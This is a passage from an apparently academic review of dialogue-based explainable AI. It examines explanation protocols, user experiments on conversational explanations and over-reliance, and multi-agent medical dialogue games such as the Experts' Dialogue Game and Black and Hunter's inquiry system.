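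Madumal and colleagues did not find Walton's examination stage. The closest thing was the explainee's acknowledgement, but in every group except the Reddit sessions, a dialogue was most likely to end with an explanation rather than an acknowledgement. The researchers attribute the difference from Walton's model to their use of real data. But their choice of data may also be responsible, because a judge or journalist has little reason to let the person they are questioning test their understanding. Recorded lessons might have given different results, since teachers regularly test their pupils.

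The researchers then tried the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which two players compete to build railway routes. A program used the opponent's moves and eye movements to predict their plans. A hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages, and the players believed they were talking to software. In one exchange, the assistant predicted a route to Kansas City because the opponent kept looking at that part of the map, and the player asked whether the opponent was heading for Pittsburgh. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players raised a new point before the current exchange had finished.

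The 95% fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hidden researcher wrote the assistant's half of every conversation according to the protocol and closed any exchange in which a player made a move outside it. Only the players could break the pattern. The study also did not compare the protocol with another one, and a protocol that allowed any move would have fitted all 101 dialogues. The result does show that people who think they are talking to a machine will mostly keep to these moves without instruction. The study did not measure whether the players understood the predictions any better, which would require experiments on users.

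### Choosing an explanation the user can follow

A protocol can specify when to explain without specifying which explanation to give. In *Providing personalized Explanations*, Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) propose a way to choose the explanation. They represent an explanation as a tree, with the claim at the root, starting facts at the leaves and steps of reasoning in between. The explainee understands the explanation if they can justify every starting fact and every step.

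The explainer does not know in advance what the explainee can justify. It rules out any explanation with a part it believes the explainee cannot justify. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest parts it is unsure about, breaking ties by the fewest steps. The explainee then marks each statement as understood or not, and the explainer uses the marks to choose again.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot why he should drink more water. The chatbot knows nothing about him and answers that being sick can lead to fluid loss, which drinking more water makes up for. The user accepts that he is sick, but marks the fluid loss, and therefore the conclusion, as not understood. Since he accepts the starting fact, the problem must be the step from sickness to fluid loss. If he had rejected the starting fact as well, the chatbot could not have told whether the step was also a problem. Explaining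 that step would be complicated, so the chatbot instead tells him that being sick makes him thirsty, so he should drink more water. He can follow every part of this, and the conversation ends.

Luo and colleagues prove that if the explainer knows at least one explanation that the explainee can follow, then some conversation under these rules ends with the explainee understanding every part of an explanation. The proof works by elimination:

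- The explainer has only finitely many explanations for the claim.
- Each failed attempt reveals a fact or step that the explainee cannot justify. This rules out the other explanations that depend on it, at least until the explainer has explained that part.
- An explanation that the explainee can follow has no such part, so it always survives, and the explainer can eventually reach it.

The guarantee sets no practical limit on how many explanations can fail before one succeeds, and a user might give up after the third. It also doesn't apply when the explainer has no explanation that suits the user, such as when a child asks a system that can explain things only in medical terms.

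The dialogue depends on truthful feedback, which Luo and colleagues assume. Users must be sincere and also right about whether they can justify each statement, so Walton's warning about false confidence applies here too. If the user wrongly believes that he follows the explanation about thirst, the chatbot records a success and stops too early. If he denies being sick because he doesn't think a cold counts, the chatbot discards every explanation that starts from sickness, including the one he would have followed. It has no rule for reconsidering his answer, so it can miss the explanation it was otherwise guaranteed to find.

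A version of Walton's examination could help with overconfidence. The chatbot could ask the user a question about each doubtful step and rely on the answer more than on his own report. The proof would then assume that the questions are accurate. Designers could check this by trying the questions out on people, whereas they have no direct way to check whether a particular user is right about his own understanding.

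Users' misconceptions are a further difficulty. In the logic that Luo and colleagues use, a statement that someone can fully justify is always true. But real users can find an explanation convincing because it fits a false belief they already hold, and they would then sincerely report that they had understood.

The method also ranks explanations by how easily the user can follow them, regardless of which reason led the system to its advice. The chatbot's move from fluid loss to thirst is harmless, since both are reasons to drink. But a bank that explained a refusal this way might give the applicant the reason she found easiest to follow, which may not be the one that led to the refusal. Luo and colleagues point to a different problem, that people can understand an explanation and still not accept it. For example, a police officer can understand that a driver was speeding to get to a party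 without accepting that as an excuse.

### What the user's objections can change

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) gives the user more power to object. The explainer opens with an explanation and must defend it. The user can question or deny the explanation and each later reply. Arioua and Croitoru's system requires the parties to switch between types of dialogue, but here one set of rules covers questions, answers and arguments. The explainer wins if the user runs out of challenges and concedes, and the user wins if the explainer has to concede. If either side finally rejects the other's point without conceding, the dialogue is a draw.

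In one example, the explainer predicts rain because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The user replies that it is sunny and not very windy. The explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717, and the user answers that the channel is unreliable, especially about the weather. If the explainer accepts this, the user wins. The whole exchange is an argument by Walton's test, because the user never accepted that it would rain.

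Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws a finished dialogue exactly when the opening explanation belongs to an admissible set, a group of arguments that do not attack one another and that together can answer every attack from outside. The outcome therefore depends on which arguments are available and how they conflict, so an explainer with a poor case should lose even if it is fluent.

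Castagna and colleagues also argue that whenever the explainer wins, the dialogue has transferred understanding to the user. This proof is much weaker because it relies on common knowledge that the participants share after agreeing on the language and the basic facts. They had this knowledge before the dialogue began, so it cannot show that anything passed from one to the other. A user might also concede only because they could think of no more objections. Castagna and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

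When the user wins, the explanation has failed, but no rule of the dialogue changes the forecast. The other systems have the same limit. Dennis and Oren treat the trace of the agent that acted as correct, and their system does not cover changes of belief after the dialogue. In Madumal and colleagues' game, a player told the assistant that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed. But the prediction program used only the opponent's eye movements and moves, so the player's remark could not affect its predictions. Luo and colleagues' chatbot revises its model of the user but never its advice. In Arioua and Croitoru's system, a statement on the list stays there even if the user successfully disputes it, so the system records a correct objection as something the user has not yet understood.

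In all these models, the system's result is fixed before the conversation starts, and the dialogue is meant to change only the user's understanding of it. This is reasonable when the result is right and the user is confused. But if a new medicine has dried the thyroid patient's skin, a good explanation dialogue could help her and the system find the exact point of disagreement but could not change the diagnosis.

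## What experiments with users have found

The dialogue systems described so far have proven properties, such as that every conversation ends, but these proofs cannot show that real users learn anything from the conversations. Experiments can show this if they measure the right outcome. A patient might say that she understands her diagnosis and trusts the system, yet be unable to say which test result would have changed the diagnosis. She might also understand the system's reasoning fully and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

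Many studies measure only what people say about an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models wrote explanations of the charts that researchers use to show what influenced a program's prediction. These explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their stated trust by 0.26. These ratings don't measure whether people read the charts correctly.

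### Ratings of BDI explanations

Most studies of BDI agents are of this kind. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that buys its owner a bus ticket although the owner usually walks or cycles home. Participants compared five explanations, which combined SAM's beliefs (no bicycle was available), desires (to let the owner catch the bus) and "valuings", or preferences between options (the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to the owner).

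People most liked explanations that combined beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that they would prefer an explanation by about eleven, while including a belief roughly doubled them. This makes sense because SAM's beliefs explain why it could choose the bus but not why it chose the bus over walking. Among 74 participants, those who trusted technology more in general tended to trust SAM more (a correlation of 0.46). But the study used only one scenario, and participants only rated and ranked the explanations.

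*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied answers to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?" In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of someone else's, the answer keeps only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

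Winikoff then showed people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full explanations. For the drone, it was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.17 with full explanations. People rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios.

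When participants saw both explanations, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, so it didn't help anyone wondering about the timing. A dialogue could avoid this problem by letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

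Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. The systems had behaved properly, so this lower confidence was mistaken. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. The study cannot show whether explanations would help people notice a robot that had misbehaved.

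### A dialogue about correct predictions

In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues let people question a program that sorts cases into categories. Users could ask for its reasons, for definitions and exact figures, or for what would have to be different for the program to give another answer. The researchers collected 60 dialogues about a basketball player's position, a style of beer and a thyroid diagnosis. Some people may have taken part more than once.

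Users asked for an explanation in 57 of the dialogues and made 331 requests in total. They often wanted more than one explanation of why the program had not chosen another category. Almost all of them eventually accepted the prediction. However, all three predictions were correct, so someone who accepted everything would have made no mistakes. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that people will use such a dialogue but not that they benefit from it.

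The explanation in the thyroid case appears to contain an error. It called the patient's T3 level "medium", but the level was 1.2, which falls in the range that Stepin and colleagues label "low". The program picks the word closest to the range of values in its rule, and that word may not suit the individual patient. A user who asked for the exact figures could have spotted the mismatch, and a study of whether users catch errors would count how many did.

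One participant commented that they wanted to know the program's second most likely diagnosis, and another asked how accurate the program was. A third wanted to go back to earlier points in the conversation, which Arioua and Croitoru's system allows.

### Conversation compared with static explanation

To find out whether dialogue itself helps, researchers have to compare it with a static explanation that contains the same information. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, did this with 306 people, who each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing the recommendation of a program that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation, and the other four could also consult the same five types of explanation through different interfaces.

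| What came with the recommendation | Switched to the program's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that also discussed the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
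| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation increased over-reliance, meaning that people became more likely to give up a correct answer for the program's wrong one. The language-model chatbot led to significantly more over-reliance than the dashboard, but the other two chatbots did not. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. The over-reliance figures rest on few decisions per person, since the program was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. He and colleagues also added the language-model group after registering their study plan, so the result for that group needs replication.

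According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the tests do not support this. The groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the program. The language-model group did worst on an objective measure, which compared the three features users named as most important to their own decision with the features that mattered most to the program. This measure is imperfect because a user who understood the program but disagreed with it would score badly.

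He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand something better than they do. Fluent answers could strengthen it.

Even when explanations improve reliance overall, they may not help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance on advice, but only because people followed correct advice more often. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a non-significant difference. An earlier randomised experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found no evidence that explanations based on features or examples improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone.

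Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested more directly whether users catch errors. They asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Charts of the model's reasoning showed implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the charts. One group could also question a chatbot, while the other had written questions and answers on the same topics. After a practice round with feedback, both groups made new predictions without this help.

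The chatbot users correctly answered 50% of questions about how the model worked, compared with 47% in the other group. They identified 34% of the regions where the model went wrong, compared with 31%. Their predictions were off by 101 bicycles on average, compared with 98. None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. However, 42 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and many participants made little use of the help.

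*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. Its 60 participants looked at five pictures that three image-recognition models had labelled identically. Highlighting showed which parts of each picture had influenced each model, and participants used it to guess which model was the most accurate. Among those who then talked with a specially trained chatbot, accuracy rose by 12 to 32 percentage points, depending on the highlighting method. Among those who instead reread the explanations for 15 minutes, it changed by no more than four points in either direction. Each combination of method and group had only five people, so the individual figures are imprecise. Trust in the explanations also rose after the conversation, by 0.65 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

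Kruschel and colleagues gave their comparison group written answers to likely questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues had theirs reread an explanation that had already confused many of them. The chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' study may have helped because it supplied missing information, and a good written guide might have worked as well.

Dialogue should help more when users misunderstand in different ways, because a fixed text cannot respond to each mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) offers some support for this. A conversational system that corrected people when they read too much into an explanation improved comprehension by 14.5 percentage points more than one that disclosed the explanation's scope.

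In the experiments above, the system had already reached its result. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) instead studied explanations that people used while still working on a plan. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 goals, not all of which could be met together. For example, a parent might not have time both to cook dinner and to take the children to a match. The participants knew how many points each goal was worth, but the system did not.

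In one experiment, 66 people could ask questions in their own words. Language-model agents translated each question into a formal query, a conventional program worked out which goals conflicted, and another agent put the answer into ordinary language. The other 65 people chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. Average scores out of 27 were 20.8 with the language models and 20.5 with the templates, and the difference was not significant. The language-model group rated the explanations more helpful.

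Fouilhé and colleagues nevertheless say that the language-model group performed better. They point out that people in this group who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but more motivated people may simply have asked more questions and also scored higher. People did need fewer questions with the conversational version, 11 on average compared with 23, because one question in ordinary language could trigger several formal queries.

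### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason why explanations often fail to improve decisions. They consider cases where a program recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. The ideal is complementary performance, where the two together do better than either alone, which requires the person to tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check.

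In one example, a program says that a maze has a way through and draws the route. Tracing the route is much easier than solving the maze, so the user can accept good answers quickly and spend time only on bad ones. This works even if the program is often wrong. Suppose a program identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct answers and judge the other 90% of images unaided, for a total accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

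Most explanations describe how the program reached its answer, not whether the answer is correct. A chart might show that an applicant's income counted heavily in a loan decision, but not whether the applicant will repay. When a program is wrong for a plausible reason, the explanation makes the error more convincing. A program can also be right for a bad reason, and the user may then reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch to check the answer. In many tasks no real check is possible, because the outcome depends on future events or on facts that neither the user nor the program has.

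For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that an explanation lets the user check the answer than that it accurately describes how the program reached it. Even if a program found its route through a maze by guessing, a drawing of the route would let the user confirm that it works.

They support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people check the program's recommendation, people and program together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the combination did not do better than both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the program's recommendation and its confidence.

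This pattern depends on which explanations count as checkable, and Fok and Weld decided that after the results had been published. They count written reasons as checkable in some question-answering tasks but not in others. A stronger test would measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and use those times to predict where explanations will improve performance.

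The newer studies mostly fit the argument. In a study by He and colleagues, participants could not check whether an applicant was creditworthy, and even the best group scored only 67%, below the program's 70%. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models, while sources, which give readers something to check an answer against, helped them reject wrong answers.

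The bicycle study may be a counterexample to Fok and Weld's theory. Participants' predictions missed by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model alone, even though the charts could not confirm any particular prediction. But the charts may have contributed nothing, because participants had also practised with the true figures and knew something about how weather affects cycling, and no group worked without the charts. If the charts did help, Fok and Weld could reply that their theory allows for explanations that expose an obvious flaw in the program's reasoning. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

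The afternoon-planning study is outside the argument's scope because people built their own plans instead of accepting or rejecting one the system recommended as best. They used the system's explanations to see which goals conflicted. This kind of user dialogue can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone check a finished answer.

Fok and Weld also question the usual way of measuring over-reliance. If two loan applications are identical but one borrower repays and the other defaults, a program that gives the same advice on both will be right about only one. Following that advice then counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the program's advice.

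By this standard, the participants in He and colleagues' study look less foolish. Someone who always followed the program would have scored 70%, more than any group's average, even though the study would have counted some of those decisions as over-reliance. This does little to justify the language-model chatbot, since people who used it took almost three times as long as those given no explanation and were not significantly more accurate. Following the program is a good policy only while it is more accurate than its user, and people who defer to it out of habit may not notice when this changes.

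### Learning and contesting decisions

An explanation that doesn't improve someone's current decision may still help them make better decisions later. Fok and Weld accept this possibility, particularly when the program is much better than people at a task and can show them patterns they had missed.

There is little evidence so far that dialogue has this effect. Kruschel and colleagues tested people after taking away their help, and participants in both groups answered about 48% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They had learned something, but perhaps only from the charts and practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise new ones.

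People who want to contest a decision need to know what it was based on. In Leofante and colleagues' loan case, the applicant needed to learn about the rule on career breaks, rather than verify a prediction about whether she would repay. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations can serve legal rights and that fairness sometimes matters more than accuracy.

For this purpose, faithfulness matters a great deal, because an explanation can be easy to check and still prevent a justified objection. Suppose the bank told her that her income was too low. She could easily confirm that it was below the bank's threshold, but if that was not the real reason, she would never learn about the rule that had excluded her.

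The loan experiment does not test whether explanations help people challenge decisions about themselves, because its participants judged other people's applications. A suitable experiment would give participants decisions about themselves, some of them wrong, and a procedure for correcting them. It could compare how many wrong decisions participants overturned after a conversation, a written explanation or no explanation, and how often they tried to overturn correct ones.

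## A protocol for agents that reason by explaining

Most user dialogues begin after the system has its result, but the thyroid experts question one another while the diagnosis is still open. Their rules must therefore specify how each question and answer affects the diagnosis. Shaheen and colleagues wrote a set of such rules, called the Experts' Dialogue Game.

### The moves and the rules

The game has two or more participants, each with a private knowledge base of facts and if-then rules in first-order logic. The others learn only what that participant says. In the thyroid case, the psychologist has a rule that tiredness, weight gain and sleeping more point to depression, and the general practitioner has a rule that the same symptoms together with cold hands point to anaemia. The endocrinologist has ten of the twelve rules in the example.

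Participants have sixteen types of move:

| Group | Moves | What a participant does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Observation, verdict, advise, concern, assert | Report a fact, give a diagnosis, recommend something, raise a worry, or state a rule |
| Requests | Explain, justify or clarify? | Ask another participant for reasons or details |
| Replies | Explain, justify, clarify, agree, retract | Answer a request, accept a statement or withdraw one |
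| Management | Prompt, end, pass | Ask for an overdue reply, vote to close the discussion, or finish a turn |

The first speaker presents the observations, diagnosis, recommendations and concerns, in that order. Participants can then make several moves in one turn and reply to any earlier move.

A participant asked to justify a claim must either justify it or retract it. A request for an explanation can only be answered with an explanation, and a request for clarification only with a clarification. The participant addressed must answer the request before replying to anything else. Others may answer it too, so two experts can build an explanation together.

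Shaheen and colleagues assume that agents can always explain and clarify what they have said. An agent that can't has no legal move. Suppose a program had learned from past cases to recommend the T3 test, but had no rule behind the recommendation. If another expert asked it to explain, it would be unable to, and the protocol would not let it withdraw the recommendation or change the subject. Bex and Walton's system avoids this problem by letting a participant admit to having no explanation.

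The definition of clarification also varies. Shaheen and colleagues first describe it as help with a term that the speaker does not understand. In the formal rules, it supplies a missing step in the reasoning, which makes it hard to tell apart from an explanation.

The game has no move for simply disagreeing with a diagnosis. A participant who doubts one can ask for a justification or propose another diagnosis, but can reply with a rule that counts against it only after someone has given reasons.

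Each participant has a commitment store, and the group has one agreement store. The moves change them as follows:

- A statement, explanation, justification or clarification goes into the speaker's commitment store.
- Agreeing to something puts it in the speaker's commitment store and in the agreement store.
- A request takes the item in question out of the agreement store, if it is there, and leaves the commitment stores alone.
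- Retracting something takes it out of the speaker's commitment store and the agreement store.
- After the dialogue ends, everything in the commitment stores "minus the conflicts" goes into the agreement store.

The dialogue ends only when every participant votes to end it. A participant who refuses can use a prompt to show which move still needs a reply, and the discussion resumes. Anything that nobody has challenged counts as agreed, which is the reason for the last rule on the list. The system outputs the final contents of the agreement store.

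### The thyroid case, turn by turn

TSH and T4, like T3, are hormones that doctors measure to check the thyroid.

| Turn | Move | Added to the speaker's commitment store | Change to the agreement store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The psychologist presents the case | Seven observations, depression, walking, healthy eating, family history | None |
| 2 | The general practitioner asks for a justification of depression | Nothing | None |
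| 3 | The endocrinologist diagnoses hypothyroidism | Hypothyroidism | None |
| 4 | The psychologist justifies depression | The rule linking three symptoms to depression | None |
| 5 | The endocrinologist objects that headache and back pain are absent | The objection | None |
| 6 | The general practitioner asks for a justification of hypothyroidism | Nothing | None |
| 7 | The endocrinologist gives one | Dry skin, family history, the rule linking them to hypothyroidism | None |
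| 8 | The psychologist accepts this and recommends three tests | The endocrinologist's reasons; TSH, T4 and T3 tests | Gains the endocrinologist's reasons |
| 9 | The general practitioner accepts the reasons and the tests, and recommends a blood count | The same reasons, the three tests, the blood count | Gains the TSH, T4 and T3 tests |
| 10 | The endocrinologist agrees to everything except T3 and votes to end | TSH and T4 tests, the blood count | Gains the blood count |
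| 11 | The general practitioner votes to end | Nothing | None |
| 12 | The psychologist refuses and prompts for a reply about the tests | Nothing | None |
| 13 | The endocrinologist asks for an explanation of the T3 test | Nothing | Loses the T3 test |
| 14 | The psychologist explains | The rule that checking for an overactive thyroid requires T3 | None |
| 15 | The general practitioner agrees with that rule | The same rule | Gains the rule |
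| 16 | The endocrinologist objects | Rules about when T3 is needed | None |
| 17 | The psychologist agrees with the objection and votes to end | The same rules | Gains the rules |
| 18–19 | The other two vote to end | Nothing | Gains the other six observations, walking, healthy eating and hypothyroidism |

The experts in this run have to settle little explicitly. The psychologist and the general practitioner agree to the reasons for the diagnosis of hypothyroidism, but nobody says "I agree" to the diagnosis itself, which enters the agreement store only at the end.

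Walking and healthy eating are also added at the end because nobody challenged them. The psychologist had recommended them along with a diagnosis of depression, which the group later dropped. This does no harm here, but if the psychologist had recommended an antidepressant and nobody had mentioned it again, the system would have recommended that too. The rules do not link a recommendation to the diagnosis behind it, so dropping the diagnosis does not reopen the recommendation.

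### Does the T3 test stay off the list?

In the variant described earlier, where the endocrinologist objects to the T3 test without first asking about it, the test stays in the agreement store. Shaheen and colleagues use this case to show why they do not allow a rule as a direct reply to a recommendation.

In the original run, the request at turn 13 removes the T3 test. But the closing rule adds the contents of the commitment stores, and the test is still in two of them because the psychologist recommended it and the general practitioner agreed. A request for an explanation doesn't change these stores, and neither expert retracts anything later. The psychologist's "Okay" at turn 17 formally agrees with the endocrinologist's rules. The psychologist could not have retracted the test in reply to the endocrinologist, because the protocol allows a retraction only in answer to a request for justification.

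So the closing rule restores the T3 test unless the test counts as a conflict, a term that Shaheen and colleagues do not define. If a conflict means a logical contradiction, the test does not count as one. Under the endocrinologist's rules, doctors need T3 to confirm a form of hypothyroidism without the usual symptoms, but the rules do not limit the need for T3 to that case. The psychologist's reason for the test, ruling out an overactive thyroid, is in the agreement store. On this reading, the closing rule restores both the T3 test and depression, which the psychologist never retracted and which no rule makes incompatible with hypothyroidism.

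The published run ends with neither of them in the agreement store, so Shaheen and colleagues must mean something broader. The closing rule would best fit the run if it left out claims whose defence failed. The group accepted the reasons for hypothyroidism, whereas the psychologist gave way over depression and T3. Leaving out every challenged claim would not fit, because the general practitioner also challenged hypothyroidism, and that diagnosis goes in. However, the stores do not record whether a defence failed, so a program would have to work it out from the dialogue history. The T3 test would be a difficult case because the general practitioner accepted the explanation for it.

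The formal definition of the agreement store adds to the confusion, because it says the store contains anything that at least two participants have in their commitment stores. The psychologist and the general practitioner both have the T3 test in theirs, so by this definition the test never left the agreement store.

Suppose the endocrinologist had instead been satisfied at turn 14 and had agreed with the psychologist's explanation. That would have added the rule about overactive thyroids to the agreement store, but not the T3 test, so someone would have to agree to the test again or the closing rule would have to bring it back. The test is in the same two commitment stores whether or not the endocrinologist is satisfied, so a closing rule that only checks whether the stores contain it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

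If the closing rule does restore the test, the original run and the variant end with the same recommendations. The endocrinologist's question would then fail the removal test, because deleting it would not change the result. The example would no longer support Shaheen and colleagues' claim that requests help resolve discrepancies in the agreement store.

One repair would be to keep a list of items that a request has removed, and to leave them out at the end unless whoever made the request has since agreed to them. Asking for a justification instead would not be enough. The psychologist could then retract the T3 test, but the test would still be in the general practitioner's store, and the closing rule collects items from everyone's store.

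### Inquiry with proofs

*An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) gives its two agents far fewer moves and proves what they will conclude. The agents can open a search, assert an argument or close a search. Each assertion contains a claim and all the facts and rules that support it, so an agent cannot give a diagnosis without its reasons.

In the paper's medical example, one agent holds a patient's records and the other works for a breast surgeon. The surgeon's agent tries to find out whether the patient should have a mammogram. Each belief has a number showing how much the agents trust it, where 1 is the most trusted. An argument is trusted only as much as its least trusted part.

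1. The surgeon's agent has a rule that breast pain unrelated to the menstrual cycle calls for a mammogram. It opens a search on this rule, which puts the rule's conditions on a shared list of statements to look for.
2. The patient's agent states that she has breast pain and that it is unrelated to her cycle.
3. The surgeon's agent combines these facts with its rule into an argument for the mammogram, at level 3.
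4. It then opens a search on another rule, that a pregnant patient should not have one. The patient's agent states that she is pregnant, and the surgeon's agent asserts an argument against the mammogram, at level 2.
5. Neither agent has anything to add, so both close. The argument against is the more trusted one, and the inquiry ends without an acceptable argument for a mammogram.

The shared list prompts the agents for information, as questions would. The patient's agent mentions the pregnancy only because the surgeon's agent has opened a search that makes it relevant.

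Most dialogue games specify only which moves are legal, but Black and Hunter also specify which legal move each agent makes. An agent asserts an argument that might affect the outcome if it can. Otherwise, it opens a search on one of its rules, or closes if no search would help. If several moves qualify, the agent chooses one using an arbitrary numbering.

They prove that every such dialogue ends, because the agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat a move. They also compare the two agents with a single agent that holds all the beliefs of both. When the two agents search for arguments, they find exactly those the single agent could build. When they test an argument against its counterarguments, they reach the same verdict as the single agent. This works because an agent closes only when it has nothing relevant left to add, so by the time both have closed, they have shared every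 argument that could change the verdict. An earlier inquiry protocol, by Leila Amgoud and colleagues, could end without finding an argument that the agents could have built together.

The agents could reach the same conclusion by sharing all their beliefs at the start. Black and Hunter prefer a dialogue because medical records are private and can be very large, and in a dialogue the agents share only what is relevant to the question.

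They concede that pooled beliefs are an ideal standard only if the agents are equally expert. When a medical student discusses a case with a consultant, the best answer may be the one the consultant would give alone. The standard is also narrow, because the agents judge only the first argument for the inquiry's topic. Suppose that argument fails because better records show that the patient's pain is related to her cycle after all. A lump might be an equally good reason for a mammogram, but the agents are not allowed to put that argument forward unless it affects whether the first one succeeds. The inquiry would then end without an argument for the mammogram, even though the agents' combined beliefs supported a sound one.

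Under this system, the thyroid experts' knowledge would oddly lead one inquiry to confirm depression and another to confirm hypothyroidism. (The system is for two agents, but Black and Hunter expect that extending it to more would be straightforward.) The psychologist's rule and the patient's symptoms make a complete argument for depression. Defeating it would take an argument that she is not depressed, and nobody has one. The endocrinologist's rule is that headache and back pain together point to depression, so it doesn't rule out depression when they are absent. A diagnosis of hypothyroidism doesn't contradict depression either.

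Black and Hunter note that some applications need a wider notion of conflict, such as one in which two alternative actions conflict. If rival diagnoses also counted as conflicting, the experts would have to choose between them, provided someone had also decided how far to trust each rule. Black and Hunter prove that two agents will do as well as one agent with the same knowledge, but if that knowledge is incomplete, the two agents will reach a poor conclusion together.

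### What requests for explanation add and cost

Black and Hunter's agents don't need to ask for reasons because every assertion includes them. The drawback is that agents must state things the other side already knows. In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (2008), Black and Hunter had already tried a version without this requirement. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves some premises unstated. For example, a man tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain, and she fills in the connection herself. If the receiving agent can't complete an argument, it replies with a move called "quiz". The speaker then adds a premise, and the exchange repeats until the receiver can agree.

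When an agent leaves out part of an argument, the receiver needs a way to ask for it. "Quiz" serves this purpose and is similar to the request for clarification in the Experts' Dialogue Game. But "quiz" works only when the receiver notices a gap. The receiver might complete the argument with premises that the speaker did not have in mind, agree, and never ask.

Shaheen and colleagues' requests fill gaps, and a request for justification also makes the speaker defend a claim or give it up. The requests also leave a more informative record. In the mammogram dialogue, an observer can see which facts and rules support each claim, but not whether either agent doubted a claim or found it hard to follow. The thyroid transcript shows that the general practitioner questioned both diagnoses and that the endocrinologist questioned the T3 test.

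Getting experts to state their reasons makes discussions longer, a tradeoff Shaheen and colleagues accept. The original thyroid discussion has 19 turns, while the variant without the endocrinologist's question has 16.

A more serious drawback of the Experts' Dialogue Game is that relevant knowledge may never be shared. Participants decide for themselves what to ask, so a fact that one of them holds can stay private because nobody thought to ask about it. By contrast, the surgeon's agent in Black and Hunter has to open the search about pregnancy if it has the rule.

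The rules alone therefore do not make the discussion an inquiry. Black and Hunter observe that a persuasion game by Henry Prakken produces dialogues much like theirs. Black and Hunter's dialogues are inquiries because the agents contribute everything relevant, whereas an agent trying to win would withhold anything that weakened its case. Shaheen and colleagues have to assume that the experts cooperate, because their rules would allow the endocrinologist to withhold such information too.

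The guarantees are missing more because of the agents' freedom to choose their moves than because of the explanations. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) works out conditions under which a successful explanation dialogue is sound and complete by the standards of formal argumentation. Attempting the same for the Experts' Dialogue Game would first require specifying how the agents choose their moves and what the closing rule does.

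### Requirements from hospital meetings

Shaheen and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that the game suits the way medical experts work. They began with informal conversations with a gynaecologist, a radiologist, a general physician and a dentist. They then searched the medical literature from 2001 to June 2021 for accounts of how doctors communicate, especially in the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. They stopped when the same ideas kept recurring, and derived 14 requirements from 14 papers.

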